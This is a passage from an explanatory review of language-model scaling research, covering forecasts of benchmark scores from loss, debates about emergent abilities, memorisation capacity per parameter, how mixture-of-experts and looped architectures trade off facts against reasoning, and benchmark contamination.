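| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
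| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Average | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

On average, the ordinary web loss forecast the scores slightly better than the loss on the tasks' answers. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose many questions keep chance errors small, and because they doubt that web loss would work as well for tasks in unusual subjects.

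The large errors on the two ARC tests came mostly from the first step, which overestimated the task loss by 7 to 16 per cent. For ARC-Challenge, the fitted exponent for model size was 0.79, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. According to the ARC-Challenge fit, growing from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.03 bits per byte, which was less than the actual drop.

Fluctuations in the task loss can give a developer some warning of such failures. The team measured these fluctuations over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, their size had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in predicting accuracy from the loss. The ten tasks included BoolQ and WinoGrande, which the team had left out of its main set of eight because they were too noisy. When the team fit accuracy directly to model size and data, without using the loss, the average error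 exceeded 30 points.

### Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks. They used the formula

error rate = c − k × e^(−gL)

where L is the loss on C4 and c, k and g are constants fitted to six small models. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, the forecast took about a twentieth of the computation needed to train the model itself. The team repeated the test with three collections of training text. The entries below show how far each forecast was off, as a percentage of the true error rate:

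| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

A forecast of the average score can be accurate even when forecasts for individual tasks are not, because tasks that improve faster than expected offset tasks that improve more slowly. The 0.05 per cent error was also partly luck. The forecast for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens was off by 3.6 per cent, and leaving the largest of the six small models out of the fit raised the error from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

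The choice of tasks also helped the forecasts. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept those on which a model with 154 million parameters beat chance by at least 10 points. This rule excludes the tasks that matter to a developer who wants to know when a model will begin to solve problems that all small models fail.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues reported tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. They called the corresponding abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples as cases. If scores on a task really stay at chance level until a threshold, the scores of smaller models don't help predict where that threshold is.

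In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many sudden jumps in benchmark scores to all-or-nothing scoring. In their simplest example, a model must get every token of a multi-token answer right. For a ten-token answer with a loss of L nats per token, the chance of success is e^(−10L). As L falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.4 to 0.1, the chance rises from 0.1 to 1.8 to 37 per cent, which looks on a plot like a flat line followed by a jump.

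Small test sets make the leap look sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that most of the curves became smooth when they used continuous measures, such as cross-entropy, and better statistics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that the same researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks through the design of the experiment.

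The survey still finds jumps in performance on modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and two translation tasks. It also questions the rule Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to decide that most BIG-Bench measures show no emergence. A measure counted as emergent only if its full range of scores was 100 times the median difference, and more might have qualified under a less demanding rule.

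The 2023 paper did not rule out real jumps, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These are properties of language, so they don't show that an ability such as arithmetic appears suddenly. Du and colleagues found more direct evidence in exam scores, which stayed at chance under continuous measures until the loss fell to 2.2 nats.

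Bhagia and colleagues provide another case, in which the results depended on the format of the question. They also gave their large models the usual exam format, with all the options in the prompt and a letter as the answer. Accuracy was at chance early in training, then rose sharply at almost the same time on every task, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the larger one. After that it rose slowly. The small models of the ladder could not be used to forecast these scores, since models need several billion parameters before they can answer this way at all.

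The other format also counts each answer as right or wrong, yet its scores rose gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump. The scores probably jumped because the models learned to connect an answer with its letter, a skill they needed for every task. When the team fitted the curve only to checkpoints after the jump, the curve forecast the final MMLU scores to within 0.4 points. But collecting those checkpoints meant completing about half of the smaller model's training run and a quarter of the larger one's.

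Whether a jump is an artefact also depends on what someone wants to know. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the question concerns what a measure shows about mastery of the task as well as the measure's mathematical form. Someone who needs a correct ten-token answer gets almost nothing from a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate and a good deal from one with 37 per cent, even if the loss fell smoothly between the two. The smoothness is useful to a forecaster because it means the loss of small models can be informative even when their scores are all zero.

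### Why the wrong options matter

A continuous measure doesn't always make a score predictable, however. The lead author of the 2023 reply reached this conclusion a year later with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, scored five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, one question at a time. They followed the score on each question through the steps that lead to accuracy:

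1. The model assigns a log probability to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. The evaluator converts this to a probability and divides it by the total probability of the available options, which gives the correct option's share.
3. The question counts as correct if that share is the largest.

At each step, they measured how closely each question's score correlated with training compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step, but only 40 per cent did at the second. Converting the shares to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The Brier score is continuous, but it uses the same shares and was no easier to predict than they were.

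The second step brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with these invented probabilities:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| Sydney | 1.5% | 12% | 12% |
| Perth | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Auckland | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Loss on "Canberra" (nats) | 3.91 | 2.81 | 0.80 |
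| Canberra's share of the four | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Result | right | wrong | right |

The small model gives no answer a high probability, but Canberra happens to rank first. The medium model gives Australian cities a higher probability, especially Sydney, which people write about more often. The probability of the right answer triples, yet the model now gets the question wrong. The loss on "Canberra" falls with each increase in model size, while the Brier score gets worse and then better.

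To forecast the result, we would also need to know how the probability of "Sydney" changes. A scaling law describes only the average loss, not the probability of a particular wrong answer, which can rise because that answer resembles the right one.

Many of these swings cancel out over thousands of questions, which is probably why a curve based only on the loss of the correct answers worked so well for MMLU and HellaSwag. Such a curve requires the wrong options to become less likely relative to the correct one at a regular rate on average, but the rate can vary between questions.

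Bhagia and colleagues tried including the wrong options in the loss by treating the options as the only possible answers and computing the cross-entropy among them. Given a large model's true value of this loss, they could predict its accuracy with an average relative error of 2.75 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary task loss. But forecasting the new loss precisely enough was much harder. On PIQA, which has two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69 nats and an accuracy of 83 per cent corresponds to a loss of 0.65 nats, so an error of a few hundredths of a nat in the forecast loss makes the accuracy forecast useless. For MMLU, the complete forecasts using the new loss were off by 9.0 and 10.4 points instead of 0.6 and 0.3.

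### How many tasks scale reliably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested and plotted each score against the loss. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, met this description. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

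- scores that got worse as the loss fell
- scores that changed direction along the way
- scores that improved, but with a lot of noise
- scores with no clear trend
- scores that rose in an S-shape.

The figure of 39 per cent depends on these criteria. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by the shape of the plots and give no numerical cut-off. They count an S-shaped rise as irregular because the flat beginning of the curve is little help in predicting the rest, whereas Bhagia and colleagues treat this shape as normal and fit it. The largest model tested on the 46 tasks had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on only 138 billion tokens, so some tasks may have lacked a trend because all the models were too weak.

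Changing the experimental set-up can also change the pattern. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten of the tasks with those of Magnusson and colleagues (2025), who had used some of the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Magnusson models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The Gadre models covered a wider range and did show a trend. The comparison excluded one of the ten tasks, Social IQa, because the software used in one study had contained wrong answer labels.

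The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the loss was measured on C4 web pages, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss. The order reversed when the same models' loss was measured on computer code, even though their CoQA scores had not changed. Someone comparing two training datasets this way could therefore favor either one, depending on the validation text.

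In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. They warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors, so they recommend using small experiments mainly to understand how a model design behaves as it grows, and relying less on exact numbers.

### Choosing training data by forecast scores

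Developers nevertheless base expensive decisions on such forecasts. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recent example. The team had to choose among three mixtures of training text, which differed mainly in their shares of web pages, mathematics and instruction data (tasks with answers, in the style used for later training).

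For each mixture, the team trained 33 small models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It measured their losses on ten validation sets, such as web text and code, and fitted a scaling law to each. It then extrapolated the losses to models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens.

The team predicted scores from losses by fitting a linear formula for each of 13 benchmarks, using checkpoints from earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The inputs were the ten validation losses and an "answer loss" for the benchmark. Unlike the task loss in the model ladder, the answer loss is computed on the model's own generated answers. It measures the model's confidence, so it would be low even for a model that is confidently wrong. The fitting procedure dropped inputs that added little to the prediction.

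| Mixture | Web text | Mathematics | Instruction data | Measured score, 1.5B | Predicted score, 7.0B | Predicted score, 31.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | in between | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The predictions reversed the measured order of the mixtures. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the instruction-heavy mixture was ahead at every checkpoint the team evaluated, and the web-heavy mixture finished last. For the planned sizes, the predictions ranked the web-heavy mixture first and the instruction-heavy one last. The team followed the predictions and based its training data on the web-heavy mixture.

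The reversal is plausible. The K2 Team expected the benefit of instruction data to level off quickly and the benefit of web text to grow with model size. A small model may also gain several points just by learning the style of test questions, which a large model can learn from far fewer examples. If so, the two curves would cross somewhere above 1.5 billion parameters.

But the predicted lead of 2.3 points is small for such a long extrapolation. The largest planned model had about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fits and 340 times as many training tokens, or roughly 7,000 times the computation. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits to the same runs can disagree widely at only 300 times the computation. Errors in the formula that converts losses to scores would partly cancel in the comparison because they would affect all three mixtures similarly, but the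 team fitted the scaling laws separately for each mixture, so errors in those wouldn't cancel in this way.

The finished models' good scores can't confirm the forecast, because the team didn't train a full-size model on either of the other mixtures. A test needing much less compute would be to fit the scaling laws without the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, predict their scores, and check whether the method ranks the instruction-heavy mixture first at that size.

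## Do memorised facts and reasoning lower the loss in different ways?

A language model can lower its loss by storing facts or by learning procedures. A fact, such as a birth date, takes up space in the model's parameters and helps only where the text mentions it again, whereas a procedure, such as carrying a digit in addition, helps wherever the same steps apply, even on problems that weren't in the training text. If this is right, extra parameters should matter most for facts. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's storage and computation separately.

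### Two ways to lower the loss by 0.0025 nats

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. Recording one person's details takes 47.6 bits (33 nats). A model that has learned which values are possible, but nothing about the person, therefore has a total loss of 33 nats on the details in one biography. Learning the details removes nearly all of that loss.

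Now take a model that learns to add two random three-digit numbers. If it knew only how often each total occurs, its loss on the answer would be about 7.4 nats. Learning to add removes this too. With the right frequencies, both kinds of learning lower the average loss by the same amount:

| | Details of a million people | Adding three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at each use | 33 nats per biography | 7.4 nats per sum |
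| Frequency in the text | one biography per 13,200 tokens | one sum per 3,000 tokens |
| Fall in the average loss | 0.0025 nats | 0.0025 nats |
| What the model must store | 47.6 million bits | one procedure for all sums |
| Gain on a new case | none for a new person | 7.4 nats for a new pair of numbers |

Each additional person adds 47.6 bits of facts to memorise, but the procedure for addition stays the same size however many sums the text contains. A model could in principle store the answers for all million pairs of three-digit numbers, but no model could store the answers for all 10^96 ways to choose 32 such numbers. The quantization model does not account for this difference because it assumes every skill takes the same number of parameters.

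### How many facts fit in a model?

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge models store by training models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times, in varied wording. To measure what the models had learned, they added up the loss on the names and details alone, because much of the average loss comes from phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from", which contain no knowledge.

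If L is a model's total loss in nats on one person's details, it has stored

47.6 − L/ln 2

bits about that person. At a loss of 10 nats, for example, 14.4 bits are still uncertain and the model has stored 33.2. A similar term counts what the model has learned about which names exist. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that, for randomly generated facts, a model can't reach such losses unless its parameters contain at least about that many bits.

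The best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, and neither did removing the feed-forward layers, where researchers usually expect to find stored facts. Models learned nearly everything as long as the dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The data on a million people, including their names, comes to about 55 million bits, so a model with about 30 million parameters can learn nearly all of it.

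At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which they estimate contain at most about 20.5 billion words. This is true only if the text holds less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they didn't measure. Their largest model was also 14 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model.

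Real training text also makes facts much harder to store. With only 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one reduced it by a further factor of 20. A model with 7 billion parameters would then retain about 350 million bits of useful knowledge instead of 14 billion. The junk reduced capacity much less when facts appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful passages cut the factor of 20 to 2, so the models could evidently learn which text to store.

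### What happens when the storage is full?

A model can have a low loss on a passage because it has memorised the passage or because it has learned to predict text of that kind. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *How much do language models memorize?* by using a reference model to represent general knowledge of the text. If the reference model has a loss of 100 bits on a passage and the trained model has a loss of 70, they count the 30-bit difference as memorised.

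They first trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 complete strings, even when trained on more. Models in this family stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

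*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with random labels and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The constant clearly depends on what the model has to store and how it trains:

| Experiment | Material | Bits per parameter | Implied total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits |
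| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits |

All four figures record what training achieved. A better training method might store more in the same network.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, using 64-token passages with no duplicates. The models memorised small datasets completely. Loss on held-out text rose as the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, which means learning general patterns. On the largest datasets, models could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones.

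Large language models are trained far beyond this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits. The corrected Hoffmann formula gives its loss as 1.974 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token. Storing the information it failed to predict in its 1.4 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 4 trillion bits, 16 times its capacity. If Chinchilla had used all its capacity to memorise passages that appeared only once, it could have lowered its training loss by at most 0.18 bits, or 0.125 nats, per token, and its loss on new text would hardly have improved.

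That limit doesn't apply to facts that recur, because one stored copy lowers the loss at every mention. In a large web collection, storing the 33 nats about a famous person lowers the loss thousands of times, while storing the same amount about an obscure person may lower it twice.

### How does the loss fall as a fact is repeated?

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the loss on invented people's details throughout training. Their main model had 44 million parameters outside its vocabulary. They tested it on sentences whose wording it had not seen for that person, so that it couldn't succeed by reciting a training sentence. The loss went through three phases:

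1. It fell quickly while the model learned which values were common. With 300 equally likely universities, for instance, this phase would end at a loss of ln 300, or 5.7 nats.
2. It stayed at that level for a while, and the model recalled almost nothing about individuals.
3. It fell again as the model learned which details belonged to whom.

The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, so it ended after roughly the same number of biographies per person.

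During the plateau, the model was learning how to look up facts. To recall someone's university, it has to connect the place where the answer belongs with the person's name. Until its attention layers make that connection, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a trained model's attention patterns into a new model, which then learned the facts without a plateau.

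As soon as the model began to recall its training examples, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. Suppose it gives one wrong university a probability of 60 per cent and divides the rest evenly among the other 299. Its loss on the right answer is then 6.6 nats, compared with 5.7 for a model that gives all 300 universities equal probability.

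These curves are averages over many people, so they don't show whether the loss on a single fact falls suddenly or gradually.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled how often each fact appeared. In one experiment they mixed biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of text, mostly educational web pages. One group of people appeared once, the next twice, and so on up to 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent as the number of exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100.

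The experiment compared ordinary 16-bit training with a method that does most multiplications in 4 bits. With the 4-bit method, models needed 1.52 times as many exposures to the biographies to reach the same recall, although their validation loss was only about 2 per cent higher. The validation text contained none of the biographies, so the loss didn't directly measure how well models recalled them. Comparing models at equal validation loss reduced the factor to 1.22, but it stayed above 1 in all six pairs of runs. The real difference at equal loss may be somewhat larger, because the 16-bit checkpoints used for that comparison had not finished their training schedule.

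Missing facts can have little effect on the loss even when the validation text contains them. In another experiment, Lu and Zhang trained and validated models on biographies alone. The people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of the fact tokens. Together with those who appeared 128 times, they accounted for three quarters, but made up only two ninths of the population. A model that has learned the frequent facts can therefore be slow to learn most of the others without raising its average loss much. In this experiment, the 4-bit method needed 1.32 times as many exposures, but its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. The models had at most about 100 million parameters, and the researchers simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware.

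Larger models also forget or fail to store much of what they read. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and let them look up passages while answering questions. Passages from a model's own training text helped 72 to 92 per cent as much as passages from new documents. If the model had retained everything useful in those passages, seeing them again should have helped much less.

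### What if a model has more storage but no more computation?

Mixture-of-experts models can add storage with almost no extra computation. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters but leaves the number used for each token nearly unchanged.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts should help with memorising more than with reasoning. There are 2^n ways to label n examples yes or no. A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it needs at least n/c parameters to memorise any possible labelling. But it doesn't need to use them all at once, because the router can send each example to an expert that stores only a share of the labels.

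Some problems instead need a wide network to combine all the information at once. Jelassi and colleagues prove this for one-layer Transformers that must decide whether two points in a graph have a common neighbour. A model that splits a fixed number of parameters among K experts must be narrower than an ordinary model by a factor of √K. With enough experts, it is too narrow to solve the problem. The proof doesn't cover networks with many layers.

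Two experiments with 12-layer models also found that extra experts helped memorisation more than reasoning. In the first, models had to memorise a phone book of invented names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book they could recall with 90 per cent accuracy depended on their total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One model with 42 million active parameters outperformed an ordinary model with ten times as many. In the second, models had to find the shortest path through new graphs with 50 points. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy depended mostly on the number of active parameters.

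Jelassi and colleagues then pretrained larger models on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. Trivia scores again rose with total parameters. On tests of common sense and mathematics, expert models did worse than ordinary models with the same total parameters. Among models with the same validation perplexity, the expert models scored higher on trivia and about the same on the other tests. Models with the same loss can therefore differ in how much factual knowledge they hold.

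In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that adding experts could make models worse at mathematics. They trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active for each token. When they added experts and kept everything else fixed, both training and validation loss fell.

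They also measured the loss on the reference answers to four tests. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of a scene, this loss fell along with the pretraining loss. On the word problems in GSM8K and GSM-Plus, it fell at first, then rose as the pretraining loss kept falling. GSM8K accuracy also stopped improving and sometimes declined. Models with more active parameters reached a lower pretraining loss before this happened, and their best results on the word problems were better.

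The word-problem scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which corresponds to a model with roughly 6 billion parameters. Trivia scores kept improving as the models grew beyond that size. Nakamura and colleagues saw a similar conflict with models trained on Python code. Among models with many active parameters, those with fewer idle experts wrote more correct programs, even though adding idle experts would have lowered their pretraining loss.

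One possible cause is that each expert receives fewer training examples as the number of experts grows. The extra storage may then help a model retain facts, while each expert receives too few examples to learn to solve problems well. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that problem-solving needs more active computation per token. Their experiments don't fully separate these causes. Changing only the learning rate or the initial parameters also produced gaps between pretraining loss and mathematics scores, so the number of experts isn't the only influence.

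Jelassi and colleagues found little difference in reasoning between mixture-of-experts and dense models at equal loss, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active experts reasoned better at the same training loss. Jelassi and colleagues always activated two experts, so they couldn't have seen this effect. Nakamura and colleagues' result also means that the single curve Du and colleagues found relating loss to performance on word problems doesn't hold when the number of active experts changes.

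### What if a model has more computation but no more storage?

A looped model uses the same layers several times before it predicts a token. Running a block of four layers six times takes about as much computation as running 24 different layers once, but the block has a sixth of the layer parameters. If reasoning depends on the number of successive steps, looping should improve it. Looping should help much less with memorising facts, because repeating a layer adds no parameters to store them in.

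In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first tested this on three kinds of artificial problems. In one, the model had to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. In another, it had to find an earlier copy of a letter, move to the letter that followed it, and repeat this 32 times. The third kind was school-style arithmetic problems written in symbols.

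| Problem | One layer, used once | One layer, repeated | Ordinary deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 times) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 times) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Symbolic arithmetic | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 times) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

A single repeated layer matched, or nearly matched, a much larger network. These problems evidently require many steps but few distinct parameters. They are also unusually regular, since the same operation solves each successive part, which suits a network that repeats one layer.

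Saunshi and colleagues trained language models on 250 billion tokens from the Pile. The ordinary model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The looped models had blocks of 4, 6, 8 or 12 layers, repeated for a total of 24 layers of computation. The looped models had lower perplexity than models that used the same blocks only once, but higher perplexity than the full 24-layer model.

On reasoning tests, the looped models scored much closer to the full model than expected from their perplexity, and sometimes beat it. They fell further behind on questions that required memorised facts. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted scores against perplexity during training. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of layers the model ran, and extra repetitions helped most on the tests that needed the most reasoning.

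Encouraging different layers to have similar parameters during training gave part of this benefit without looping. It improved reasoning but left perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text on average, about the same.

Looped models and expert models thus depart from ordinary ones in opposite directions:

| Change to the model | Total parameters | Computation per token | Ability that gains most |
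|---|---|---|---|
| More experts, same number active | more | about the same | recalling facts |
| More repetitions of the same layers | the same | more | reasoning |

Facts and reasoning appear to contribute to the loss in different ways. If they contributed in the same way, both changes should move a model along one curve of ability against loss, but they move it off that curve in different directions.

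### Different skills, different best sizes

The Hoffmann formula gives the best split between parameters and training data for the average loss, but the best split can differ for individual skills. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) compared factual questions with code and found that the best split favoured more parameters on every factual benchmark and more training data on every code benchmark.

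The researchers formed this hypothesis on one group of benchmarks, and it held on all the others they had set aside to check it. A larger share of knowledge-rich text in the training mixture lowered the loss on factual questions and increased the best model size for them. MMLU was the only held-out factual benchmark where this didn't happen.

Suppose that both exponents in the scaling formula are 0.35 and that a skill has a size constant A twice as large as the average, because a shortage of parameters raises its loss more. The best model for the skill then has 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as many parameters as the best model for average loss, and trains on 2.7 times fewer tokens.

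Code also tests memory, though, because programmers have to remember the names of functions as well as plan an algorithm. Not every study finds a clear division between facts and reasoning, either. Singh and colleagues fitted the scaling law separately to nine benchmarks. For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the exponent was 0.96 for data and only 0.23 for model size. For Natural Questions, another factual test, both were about 0.36. These exponents don't refute the pattern, because the best model size also depends on the constants A and B. But the fits were imprecise. When Singh and colleagues used them to predict results for a model size they had left out, the average error was 21 per cent for SimpleQA and 17 per cent for Natural Questions.

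### Do tests and networks keep the two apart?

Researchers disagree about which tests measure reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues group HellaSwag with their reasoning tests, while Nakamura and colleagues use it to test memorisation. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the likely next event in a scene, which can require an inference but can also depend on having read about many similar scenes. School science questions also mix recall and reasoning. To work out why a plant dies in a dark room, a model must know that plants need light and apply that fact.

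Memorisation can raise mathematics scores too. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on new problems and on similar problems from the training data, which each model had been trained on once. Above about 159 million parameters, accuracy dropped more from training problems to new ones for expert models, apparently because their extra storage helped them memorise some solutions. The general-text mixture also included the benchmarks' training sets, so part of the improvement on those tests may have come from training on questions in the same style.

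The boundary between memorised facts and reasoning is also unclear inside the network. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model couldn't store facts about individuals efficiently until it had learned a general way to look them up. That lookup is a procedure because it works for every person in the dataset, even though the facts it retrieves are specific to each one.

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the distinction in the model's parameters. Like POLCA, their method uses the curvature of the average loss. Moving the parameters along a direction that the model uses to recite one passage has a large effect on that passage but barely changes the average loss. The average loss curves more sharply along the directions of a shared mechanism, because many texts depend on it.

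Removing directions with low average curvature made the models recite much less of their training text word for word. Recall of facts and arithmetic also got worse, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage were largely preserved. A language model may do arithmetic partly with specialised components that it uses for little other text, even if those components work on new sums. Low curvature therefore indicates that a direction is narrowly used, not necessarily that it stores memorised content.

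### What can the loss curve reveal about the kind of learning?

A gap between training and validation loss shows only that a model has memorised exact wording. Held-out text mentions many of the same people, places and events as the training text, so learning that Marie Curie discovered radium lowers both losses, just as learning to add does.

The shape of the loss curve doesn't distinguish memorised facts from reasoning either. The loss plateaus and then falls both on invented people's details and on the artificial odd-or-even subtasks that Michaud and colleagues studied. During a plateau, a model may be learning a procedure, a way to look up facts, or both.

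An estimate of how much a model can store sometimes rules out memorisation as the explanation for its correct answers. A model with a million parameters can hold 2 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, so if it correctly answers tens of millions of unrelated random questions, it can't have stored every answer separately. This calculation is rarely possible for ordinary text, because the same fact recurs in different words and nobody knows how many separate facts the text contains.

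The loss is more informative when researchers divide the text by what a correct prediction requires. In the example at the start of this section, the two models have equal average losses, but they differ by 7.4 nats on sums that neither has seen and by up to 33 nats on the biographies that only one has learned. Lu and Zhang got similar information by grouping facts by how often they appeared. Such counts are hard to obtain for ordinary pretraining text, and a problem that looks new may have appeared in another form. Researchers therefore need separate tests to find out whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out.

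## How can a test tell recall from reasoning?

A model can answer a test question by reasoning or by recalling text from its training. Recall is possible when the training text is contaminated, meaning that it contains test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a model can solve 50 per cent of a benchmark's questions by reasoning, but 10 per cent of the questions were in its training text with their answers, and it remembers all of those. Its score is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 per cent, and the score alone doesn't show that recall added five points. Contamination can lower the loss on held-out text in the same way, as it may have done for Chinchilla on WikiText-103.

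### Searching the training text for the test

The usual check for contamination is to search the training text for runs of words from the test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, searched samples of up to a million documents from four collections of web text for runs of 13 words from 12 benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the questions had a match in any sample. The other three had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages: 11.3 per cent of questions for BoolQ, 4.9 per cent for the science test SciQ and 1.4 per cent for MMLU. The BoolQ matches probably matter little, because the evaluator gives the model the passage with the question anyway, and a copy of the passage doesn't include the yes-or-no answer.

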